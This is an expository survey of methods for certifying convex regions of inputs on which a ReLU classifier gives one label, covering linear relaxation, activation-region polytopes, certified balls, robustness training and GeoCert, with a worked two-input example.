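# Convex inner approximations of adversarial regions in neural network verification

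## What it means to certify a region from the inside

Neural network verification uses formal methods to prove statements about what a trained network computes. Most of its tools determine whether any point in a given neighbourhood of an input gets the wrong label. A smaller line of work instead builds a convex set of inputs and proves that the network gives every point in the set the same label. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The usual candidates are balls, polytopes (bounded sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities) and boxes, which give each feature its own independent interval.

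The set contains inputs on which the network fails if the label is wrong, and safe inputs if the label is right. It lies inside the true region, which usually has a more complicated shape, so researchers call the set an inner approximation or underapproximation.

### Classifiers, margins and adversarial regions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function (Bollig 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the unit's pre-activation, the weighted sum that reaches it. The unit is on if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. A ReLU classifier computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

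Such a network is piecewise linear, and each piece is a polyhedron, a set defined by linear inequalities (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). An input's activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region, on which the network is linear.

The score margin measures how clearly one label beats another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the true label's score minus a rival's. If this margin stays positive against every rival throughout a neighbourhood, every point there keeps the true label. Failures are easier to describe with the sign reversed. Let g(x) be the score of a chosen wrong label minus the highest score among the other labels. The wrong label wins wherever g(x) > 0, and if ties count as failures, the condition becomes g(x) ≥ 0.

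An adversarial example is an input that is close to an original input, by a stated measure, but gets a wrong label. The adversarial region is the set of all inputs in the allowed neighbourhood of the original that get the chosen wrong label. The inputs that keep the right label make up the safe region, and the same methods certify it with the labels exchanged.

### What a certified region is for

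An adversarial example is a single point, so finding one shows that the network can fail, but not whether the failure is limited to those exact input values or covers much of the neighbourhood. A certified set around the example gives a lower bound on the size of the failure region. It also shows which features can vary, and by how much, while the network still fails.

Safe regions serve as operating ranges. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran their verifier on 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. People specified that range and the tool checked it, whereas a method that builds inner approximations starts from the label and produces the range. Ranges can also describe less physical inputs, such as text.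 In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which one benchmark draws a box around the numerical representations of many rewordings of one sentence. The verifier must show that the network puts every point of the box in the same class.

A third use is explaining or contesting a decision. Suppose a network refuses someone a loan. A single nearby input that would have led to approval is a fragile explanation, because the applicant will never match it exactly. A certified region of approval gives ranges of income and debt within which the network would approve any combination. If a certified region of refusal covers every plausible value of the applicant's true income, correcting an error in the recorded income will not change the outcome. But if a region of approval includes some of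 those values, the applicant has grounds for a complaint. This differs from Bollig's fairness property for loan decisions, which compares applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

### A network with two inputs

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g = h1 + h2 − 1.

The allowed inputs form the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, which has area 4. The original input is (0, 0), where g = −1 and the label is correct. At (1, 0) both hidden units output 1, so g = 1 and the point is an adversarial example.

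Each activation pattern turns g into a plain linear function, so the adversarial region comes out one piece at a time. (Where two pieces meet, their formulas agree.)

| Units on | Part of the box | g on that part | Adversarial where | Adversarial area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2x1 − 1 | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 2.75 |
| h1 only | x2 ≥ x1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| h2 only | x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
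| neither | the point (0, 0) | −1 | nowhere | 0 |

Only one unit is on in two corner triangles of area 1/2 each, and both are on in the remaining area of 3. The condition x1 ≥ 1/2 cuts a triangle with base 1 and height 1/2 from the part where both are on, leaving 2.75. The line g = 0 cuts each corner triangle in half, leaving 1/4 in each. The total is 3.25 out of 4.

This region is not convex. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) both belong to it, with g = 0, but their midpoint is the original input, where g = −1. The region is still not convex if ties (g = 0) are excluded, because g = 0.2 at both (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) but g = −0.6 at their midpoint.

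The safe region, by contrast, is a convex trapezoid with corners (0, −1), (1/2, −1/2), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) and an area of 0.75. It is convex because both hidden units in this network enter g with a positive weight, which makes g a convex function. Trained networks generally mix positive and negative weights, and then neither region has to be convex.

The trapezoid also limits how much of the true region any single convex set can cover. If a convex set avoids the trapezoid, some straight line separates the two. The line x1 = 1/2 leaves the most room, with an area of 3 on the side away from the trapezoid. Coverage, the share of the true region's volume that an inner approximation contains, therefore has a maximum of 3/3.25, or about 92 per cent.

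### Why exact verification is hard

The table has one row for each activation pattern, and splitting every unit into its two cases can produce 2^n subproblems for n units, as Katz and colleagues note. Geometry rules out many of these when the input has few features. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that for d input features, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most w units in each hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows at most in proportion to w^((ℓ−1)d). For an image with thousands of pixels, that is still far too many to go through. The paper also proves that going through all the pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case, provided the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely believed conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula has a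 solution takes exponential time.

Even deciding whether the adversarial region is empty is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of that proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

One half of an NP-completeness proof must show that every "yes" answer has a short witness that can be checked in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the witness, but they don't bound how many digits it needs. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of every ReLU. With those states fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them.

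The other half encodes a logical formula as a network, with one input for each true-or-false variable. A network input can also take values other than 0 and 1, such as 0.4, and the component meant to exclude such values let through everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replace it with max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Restricting the architecture does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard with one layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks only four units wide, even when the sets of allowed inputs and target outputs are convex. Certifying a region requires proving that it contains no exception, rather than finding one, and no known form of proof for this is always short.

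Verification tools have become much better than these worst-case results might suggest, but they still run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds for each task, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided, and for one classifier the share was 14.33 per cent. Each task concerned a single ball around one image. Computing the exact region is at least as hard as deciding one of these tasks, because anyone who has the region can see whether it is empty.

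### Outer bounds on outputs, inner sets of inputs

Convex sets became prominent in this field for the reverse purpose. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, consider all the score vectors that a network f can produce when each coordinate of the input x changes by at most ε:

Z = { f(x + Δ) : every coordinate of Δ lies between −ε and ε }.

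Wong and Kolter call Z, the set of outputs the network can produce from inputs in the ball, the adversarial polytope. The name can mislead here because Z consists of outputs and is generally not convex. They enclose Z in a larger set, the convex outer adversarial polytope, and minimise the score of the true label minus the score of a rival over that set, which is a linear program. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no input in the ball can change the label. By training against this bound, they obtained a classifier of handwritten digits with a provable test error below 5.8 per cent against any change of at most 0.1 per pixel.

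The larger set contains score vectors that no input produces, but Zhao stresses that this is harmless as long as the set includes every score vector that an input does produce. Let S be a set of inputs, f(S) the set of its true outputs, and O any set that contains f(S). If the wrong label wins at every point of O, it also wins at every point of f(S), so every input in S gets the wrong label. The outer approximation O of the outputs therefore proves that S lies inside the adversarial region, which makes S an inner approximation of that region.

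If O is too large, the proof may fail and one has to try a smaller S, but a false claim will never be certified. By contrast, an outer approximation of the adversarial region itself, in input space, would contain every failure along with some harmless inputs. It could be used to flag possible failures, but not to show that any particular input fails.

Each ball that Wong and Kolter certify can be seen as an inner approximation of a safe region. Its shape and radius are fixed beforehand, whereas an inner-approximation method has to find them.

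### Linear relaxation

To compute O, most methods replace each ReLU by straight lines that bound it from above and below, a step known as linear relaxation. They first need limits l ≤ z ≤ u on the unit's pre-activation over the input set S. If l ≥ 0 the unit is on throughout S and its output is h = z. If u ≤ 0 it is off throughout and h = 0. Neither case needs an approximation. The difficult units have l < 0 < u, and for them Wong and Kolter use the tightest convex enclosure of the graph:

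h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The upper edge is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). Smaller input sets give narrower intervals and smaller gaps.

The triangle still leaves a linear program to solve. A cheaper method keeps one lower and one upper line for each unit. For the lower line, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, allow the whole family

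h ≥ a·z, with a anywhere in [0, 1].

Every member is valid. For positive z, a·z is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced CROWN, a method for combining such lines across a network. CROWN starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. For a lower bound, it substitutes the lower line for each unit with a positive weight and the upper line for each unit with a negative weight. At the input, this gives a linear function L with L(x) ≤ g(x) for every x in S. Finding the minimum of L over a box requires no search, because it is reached by setting each feature to whichever end of its interval makes L smaller. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Xu and colleagues then used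 gradient methods to adjust the slopes a and make the bound as tight as they could.

In the two-input network, let S be the part of the box with x1 ≥ 0.8. Both pre-activations then range over [−0.2, 3], so neither unit has a fixed state. With a = 1 for both, the linear lower bound is

L(x) = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2x1 − 1,

which is at least 0.6 on S. Every point of S is therefore adversarial, and an area of 2.4 is certified, 74 per cent of the region. The upper lines give g ≤ 3.125. So the outer approximation of the outputs is the interval [0.6, 3.125], and the true range is [0.6, 3]. With a = 0 for both units the lower bound would have been −1, which is correct and proves nothing. One can also keep only those points of a set where L is at least 0, and so obtain a polytope from the bound itself.

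### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if its certified regions never contain a point with the wrong property. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it checks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides the field into constraint-based methods, which encode the network exactly and are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which propagate a whole set of inputs through the network at once and are approximate.

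Linear relaxation on its own is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to certify a box that is safe. In the two-input network, consider the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.3 and −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5, which is on the safe side. The pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 0.8], and the upper lines give g ≤ −0.015, which proves the box is safe. If the box is extended to x1 = 0.35, it is still safe, since the true maximum of g is −0.15, but the upper bound rises to 0.07. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general rule that safety is undetermined when the bound is positive.

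The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits a troublesome unit into its on and off cases, bounds each case separately and takes the worst result. Splitting both units of the example leaves only exact linear pieces, and the bound drops to −0.15. Xu and colleagues caution that splitting with linear bounds alone does not guarantee completeness, because the bounds can miss that a combination of on and off states is impossible. Their verifier uses linear programming to detect such cases. Incompleteness matters less for inner approximations than for yes-or-no verification, because a loose bound can still yield a region, though a smaller one, and coverage measures how much is lost.

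Unsoundness is far worse, and programs do have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early-stage entry. One benchmark is designed to catch such errors by encoding logical formulas with known answers as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do.

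Rounding is a subtler problem. Many proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in finite precision, and Ladner and colleagues note that a point very close to a boundary can change sides depending on how the network is executed. The point (0, 1) in the example lies exactly on the boundary, since g is 0 there. Requiring g to exceed a small positive threshold excludes a thin strip of the region and keeps the certified set away from such points, provided the threshold is larger than the rounding error.

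## The polytope on which the network is exactly linear

Inside the activation region of a given input, every unit's state is fixed, so there is no need for linear relaxation, which approximates units whose state is unknown. A single forward pass gives the states, and these determine the inequalities that define the region.

### One inequality per unit

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, build the list one layer at a time. Run the network on an input x and record which units are on. For hidden layer k, let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. As long as the states stay the same, applying the ReLUs of that layer just means multiplying by Dₖ. The pre-activations of layer k at another input y are then Vₖy + aₖ, where

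V₁ = W₁, a₁ = b₁,

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖVₖ, aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁,

and Wₖ and bₖ are the weights and biases of layer k. Each row of Vₖ belongs to one hidden unit and is the gradient of that unit's pre-activation with respect to the input. Writing v for the row and a for the matching entry of aₖ, the unit contributes one inequality:

v·y + a ≥ 0 if the unit is on at x, and v·y + a ≤ 0 if it is off.

The formula for a unit in a later layer is valid only where all the earlier units keep their states. This causes no trouble, because the earlier units' inequalities are on the same list, so a point that satisfies the whole list reproduces the pattern layer by layer. (A unit exactly at zero outputs 0 whether it counts as on or off, so including the boundary does no harm.)

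The list has one inequality for each hidden unit. *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) points out that many of these are usually redundant, so the region has fewer faces than the list has inequalities. The region can also be unbounded. It is always unbounded when the network has fewer hidden units than inputs, because some direction of movement then leaves every pre-activation unchanged. The limits on the allowed inputs bound the region and make it a polytope in the strict sense.

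The inequalities so far ensure that the network is linear on the region, but not that it assigns the same label throughout. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) adds one inequality for each rival label. Because the scores are also linear on the region, requiring label c to score at least as high as a rival label s gives another linear inequality in y. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope on which c has the highest score or ties for it. This polytope is a convex inner approximation of the adversarial region if c is the wrong label, and of the safe region if c is the right one. The derivation uses no loose bounds, so the polytope contains every point that shares both the pattern and the label of x.

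### The polytope at (1, 0)

At the adversarial point (1, 0) of the two-input network, both units are on. Their inequalities are x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, or |x2| ≤ x1 for short, and since g = 2x1 − 1 there, the class inequality is x1 ≥ 1/2. Within the box of allowed inputs, the polytope

x1 ≥ 1/2, |x2| ≤ x1

has an area of 2.75. That is 85 per cent of the adversarial region, compared with 74 per cent for the strip x1 ≥ 0.8, which linear relaxation certified, and 92 per cent for the best possible convex set.

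The missing area lies in the two corners where only one unit is on. Half of it, a triangle of area 1/8 in each corner, could be added to the polytope while keeping it convex. The units' inequalities exclude these triangles even though they have the same label as the polytope. A method that drops inequalities the proof does not need can recover the triangles.

### Certified balls

A polytope with thousands of faces in hundreds of dimensions is hard to interpret, and even its volume is hard to compute. Ponomarchuk and colleagues estimate that the computation required by recent methods for approximating the volume scales as the number of inequalities times the fourth power of the number of inputs. A ball around x is described by its radius alone, which we can find with elementary geometry.

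The hyperplane of a unit is the set of points where the unit's linear formula equals zero. Its distance from x is

|z| / ‖v‖,

where z is the unit's pre-activation at x and v its gradient. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures distance. For ordinary (ℓ2) distance the dual is the ordinary length of v. For a ball in which each feature may change by up to r (an ℓ∞ ball), the dual is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, because changing every feature by r in the worst direction changes z by r times that sum. For a ball that limits the total change over all features (ℓ1), the dual is the largest absolute value in v.

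The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance from x to the edge of the linear region, or edge distance. Applying the same formula to the differences between label scores gives the label distance, which is the distance from x to the nearest class boundary of the local linear function. Croce and colleagues prove that no input closer to x than the smaller of the two can have a different label. If the label distance is smaller, it is the exact distance to the network's nearest class boundary, because the nearest boundary point of the linear function lies inside the region, where the network equals that function, and every point outside the region is at least as far away.

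At (1, 0) the label distance is the smaller or joint smaller in all three norms:

| Ball | Edge distance | Label distance | Certified radius | Area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (ℓ2) | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 24% |
| Square (ℓ∞) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Diamond (ℓ1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |

A ball is therefore much easier to describe than the polytope but certifies a much smaller region. Part of the loss comes from centring the ball at (1, 0). A linear program can find the largest ball that fits anywhere inside a polytope. Here it is the disc around (1.25, 0) with radius 0.75, which raises the coverage to 54 per cent and still contains (1, 0).

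The certificate is weaker when the edge of the linear region is closer than the nearest failure. The safe point (0.25, 0) is 0.25 away from the nearest failure, but the hyperplanes of the two units are only 0.177 away, so the method certifies only 0.177. At the original input (0, 0) it certifies nothing, because both pre-activations are exactly zero and the edge distance is therefore 0, although the nearest failure is 0.5 away. Croce and colleagues set such points aside because almost no input lies exactly on a boundary, but the method certifies only a very small radius for inputs very close to one. The obvious remedy is to use balls that extend into neighbouring regions.

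Singla and Feizi use the same minimum of two distances under the name "simplex certificate". They report that computing it takes about a tenth of the time of earlier methods based on linear bounds. Croce and colleagues concede that their radii are slightly smaller than those from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and they value the formula mainly because training can maximise it directly.

### Training for larger regions

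The radii for normally trained networks are tiny, and the work of 2018 and 2019 concentrated on training networks with larger ones. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, were concerned more with explaining predictions than with adversarial examples. People often explain a prediction by the gradient of the output, which shows how strongly each feature affects it, but such an explanation is of little use if the gradient is completely different at a point very close by. The gradient is constant inside an activation region, so the edge distance measures how far the explanation holds.

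Computing the edge distance requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and running back-propagation once per unit is slow. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the on/off states at x, which makes the network linear, and feed it the zero vector and, for each feature, a vector with 1 in that feature's position and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the pre-activations for the zero vector from those for a feature's vector gives the derivatives of all units with respect to that feature. The network can process all these inputs in parallel. For the two-input network, the inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the differences give the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1).

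The natural training objective would reward a large value of the smallest |z|/‖v‖. Lee and colleagues found this too rigid to optimise well, since only the closest unit matters and its gradient stands in the denominator. Their method, ROLL (short for "robust local linearity"), adds a penalty for each unit instead:

‖v‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|).

The penalty pushes the pre-activation away from zero until its absolute value reaches 1, and it pushes the gradient towards zero. Both changes move the hyperplane away from the training point. Support vector machines use the same method to keep a class boundary away from the data. ROLL averages the penalty over the units where it is highest, or over all of them.

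The main experiment used a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Lee and colleagues picked two models, the ones with the largest median ℓ2 edge distance on the validation images at the same validation accuracy as the ordinary network and at one percentage point lower. The table gives results on the test images.

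| Training | Accuracy | Median edge distance | Linear regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. No two test images shared a linear region in the ordinary network, but in the network with the largest regions, images of similar-looking digits such as 1 and 7 sometimes did, so a certified region also needs the class inequalities.

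One training step took 0.0013 seconds without the penalty, 0.31 seconds with back-propagation for every unit and 0.027 seconds with the frozen network. An approximation that samples three features at a time reduced the time to 0.003 seconds. The gain was smaller for a recurrent network that identifies speakers, where the median was about 3.4 times as large at equal accuracy. Lee and colleagues had tuned that network on its test set.

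For an 18-layer network on colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues considered the edge distances too computationally demanding without a cluster of processors, so they sampled points near each photograph and compared gradients instead. The median change in the gradient was only about 6 per cent smaller than with ordinary training, which is evidence of a slightly steadier gradient but does not certify any region.

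Croce and colleagues were after robustness, so their penalty, which they call the maximum margin regulariser, uses both distances:

max(0, 1 − edge distance/γ) + max(0, 1 − label distance/γ′).

The constants γ and γ′ set how far away the hyperplanes and class boundaries should be. The distance to a class boundary counts as negative for a misclassified point, so such a point always incurs a penalty. In practice, the penalty is averaged over several of the nearest hyperplanes so each update moves more than one.

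They evaluated this by bounding the robust error, the share of test images that some permitted change can cause the network to misclassify. Attacks give a lower bound on this share and proofs give an upper bound. The permitted change in the following results was 0.1 per pixel, and the network was a small convolutional one for MNIST:

| Training | Ordinary test error | Lower bound on robust error | Upper bound on robust error |
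|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 1.26% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Regulariser plus adversarial examples | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Training on adversarial examples alone gave a network that attacks rarely fooled, but the verifiers could prove nothing about it. The regulariser closed this gap between resisting attacks and being provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised ordinary test error much more, from 24.6 to 35.4 per cent, and the two bounds still differed by 6 points.

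Pushing the edge of the linear region away from the data mattered specifically for the proofs. Croce and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the label distance alone. For a ten-layer traffic-sign classifier, the average ℓ2 radius that a verifier could prove was 0.12 with this penalty and 0.64 with the full regulariser. Units that switch state near the data slow exact verifiers down. On 1,000 digits, an exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and certified about 1 per cent of the points. On networks trained with the regulariser, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3 per cent.

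How often the ball is exact depends heavily on the network. For a traffic-sign classifier with one hidden layer, trained with the regulariser, the label distance was the smaller one for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, so the exact distance to the nearest failure was known. Croce and colleagues tested a leading attack on these images, and for 2,330 of them it found an adversarial example at least 10 per cent further away than the nearest one. With ordinary training, the exact distance was known for only about 1 per cent of the images. For convolutional networks, it was known for less than 0.1 per cent of images on every dataset they tried, even with the regulariser.

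### Verifying one region at a time

Most verification work went on to relax the uncertain units and split them only where the bounds are too loose. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the whole input set into regions where the network is exactly linear. Its algorithm goes through the network unit by unit, using a solver to check whether each unit can be on and whether it can be off, given the states chosen so far. If both are possible, it copies the problem and follows each case separately. Each complete list of states describes one region, on which the property to be verified involves no ReLUs.

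Whether this helps depends on the number of regions. In tests on small networks, the gain was large for an obstacle-detection task with many regions and a general-purpose logical solver. It was much smaller for a multiplication task with few regions and a linear-programming solver, where Girard-Satabin and colleagues suspect that enumerating the regions took more computation than it saved. They also reimplemented the regulariser of Croce and colleagues, this time to reduce the number of regions.

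### How regions shrink and multiply

The edge distance is a minimum over all hidden units, so a unit added to the last hidden layer, where it leaves the other hidden units unchanged, can reduce it but never increase it. Depth has a stronger effect, because later layers can fold the input space and repeat the same pattern in many places. Ponomarchuk and colleagues use an example with a single input between 0 and 1:

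F(x) = max(1 − 3x, 0, 3x − 2).

Two ReLU units compute F, which has three linear pieces. Applying F to its own output gives seven pieces, and applying it once more gives fifteen. With L layers there are 2L units and 2^(L+1) − 1 pieces, the narrowest of which has width 1/3^L. Ten layers give 2,047 pieces from 20 units, and some pieces are less than 0.00002 wide.

Such constructions are worst cases. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) cites evidence that networks trained in the usual way have fewer regions. They can still have a great many, since each of the 10,000 test digits was in a different region.

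An activation region can also be smaller than it needs to be. If we add a third hidden unit to the two-input network, in a second layer, with pre-activation h1 − 2h2 and output weight 0, g does not change. The new unit is off at (1, 0), and its pre-activation is −x1 + 3x2 when the first two units are on, so it adds the inequality x2 ≤ x1/3. The certified area falls from 2.75 to 2, which is 62 per cent of the adversarial region. Trained networks contain milder versions of this, in which a unit's effects cancel or barely reach the output.

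### What counts as a linear region

Whether the third unit creates a new linear region depends on how a linear region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature. The table applies them to the two-input network within its box, the same network with the idle third unit, and an example of theirs that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Definition | What forms one region | Two-input network | With idle unit | max(−y, min(0, −x)) |
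|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All points with the same pattern | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Proper activation region | The same, if it has full dimension | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Convex region | A piece in the smallest division into convex linear pieces | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set with one linear formula | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest connected set with one linear formula, thin extensions included | 3 | 3 | 3 |
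| Affine region | All points that fit one linear formula, connected or not | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two-input network has four regions by one definition and three by the others because the pattern with neither unit on occurs only at the point (0, 0). The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes.

The differences have led to mistakes. Stargalla and colleagues describe a 2024 paper whose test assigns two points with the same gradient to different regions if the gradient at their midpoint is different. This would be correct if regions were always convex, but the paper's own definition allows non-convex regions.

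For certification, the activation region has two advantages over the larger sets: it is always convex, and a single activation pattern determines it. The full set on which one linear formula holds can be nonconvex and even disconnected, and it is hard to find. Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under any of the last four definitions. Finding the full set for one formula would answer that question, because one could then check whether the set fills the input space. With one hidden layer the question is easy, but counting the regions exactly is still intractable under all six definitions.

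### Exactly linear and nearly linear

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu that neighbouring activation regions tend to have similar gradients, so a network can remain nearly linear across many of them. The linear function from one region can therefore approximate the network well beyond that region, although it is guaranteed to be exact only within it.

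Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far this approximation holds for image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They took seven trained encoders and 1,000 photographs, moved each photograph in 2,048 random directions and compared the change in the output with the linear prediction. They recorded the first distance at which the size or direction of the change differed from the prediction by more than 10 per cent on average.

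In random directions, the median distance at which the linear approximation failed ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels causes an error of about 0.29. The approximation failed much sooner in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, where the median for four of the seven encoders was at or below the smallest distance measured, 0.0066 grey levels. ResNet-50 is the only one of the seven that is a ReLU network with exact activation regions, and its median in random directions was 0.15. So even if the nearly linear range extends many times farther than the exact region, it covers very little of what an attacker could do.

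It also doesn't prove anything about labels. In the two-input network, the formula g = 2x1 − 1 is exact at the safe point (0.25, 0). At (0.2, 1), the same formula gives −0.6, which would make the point safe, but the true value is 0.2, so the point is adversarial. An average over sampled directions can miss such a point.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that uses the local linear function to compute the nearest class boundary and then steps just past it. If the classifier were linear over that distance, the first step would always change the label. Across four classifiers, the first step changed the label for 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of the images. Even among steps short enough to stay within the nearly linear range, 10 to 43 per cent left the label unchanged.

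## Balls that extend across several linear regions

A ball that stops at the first activation boundary can be far smaller than necessary, because the label often stays the same on the other side. In the two-input network, ignoring the edges of the box, both units are on at the adversarial point (1, 0.9), but the pre-activation of h2 is only 0.1, so its hyperplane x2 = x1 is 0.07 away. Beyond that hyperplane h2 is off, g equals x1 + x2 − 1, and the points are still adversarial. The nearest point on the decision boundary is the corner (1/2, 1/2) of the safe trapezoid, at a distance of √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64. Stopping at the hyperplane therefore reduces the radius by eight-ninths and the disc's area by almost 99 per cent.

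One can find the larger ball by exploring the neighbouring activation regions one after another, or by giving the whole network to an optimisation solver that determines the units' states.

### GeoCert: exploring regions in order of distance

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced GeoCert in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019). GeoCert finds the largest ball around a fixed centre within which the label does not change, for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

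The method of Jordan and colleagues relies on how activation regions fit together. It restricts each region to the part with the centre's label. Any two of the resulting polytopes that touch share a complete face of both, so the corner of one never rests against the middle of another's side. Such a collection is called a polyhedral complex. Jordan and colleagues prove that ReLU networks always produce one, using an argument that adds the hidden units one at a time. A first-layer unit cuts every existing polytope with the same hyperplane. A later unit may cut each polytope along a different hyperplane, but because the network is continuous, the cuts in neighbouring polytopes meet at the face they share.

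In a polyhedral complex, a facet (a face with one dimension fewer than the space) is inside the union of the polytopes if it belongs to two of them and on the boundary if it belongs to only one. The boundary is therefore easy to identify, and it has at most as many pieces as the polytopes have inequalities. If the polytopes don't form a polyhedral complex, the boundary can be far more complicated. Jordan and colleagues construct k polytopes in n dimensions, each with only two inequalities, whose union has a boundary made of at least on the order of k^(n−1) convex pieces.

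The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the polytope that contains the centre, compute the distance from the centre to each of its facets, and put the facets in a queue sorted by distance.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If the label changes at this facet, stop. Its distance is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise, cross to the polytope on the other side. If it is new, add its facets to the queue. Go back to step 2.

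Barring coincidences in the weights, crossing between two activation regions changes the state of exactly one unit, which *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes as flipping one bit in the list of states. The distance to a facet can be larger than the distance to its hyperplane, because the nearest point of the hyperplane may lie outside the facet. GeoCert therefore computes the distance to each facet by solving a small linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, or a small quadratic program for ℓ2 balls.

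The first polytope has three facets, whose distances from (1, 0.9) are 0.07 for the one on x2 = x1, 0.64 for the one on the class boundary x1 = 1/2, and 1.49 for the one on x2 = −x1. GeoCert crosses the facet on x2 = x1 and finds the next polytope's class boundary, x1 + x2 = 1, which is also 0.64 away because the nearest point on both class boundaries is the corner (1/2, 1/2). The next facet to leave the queue is a class boundary, so GeoCert stops and returns 0.64.

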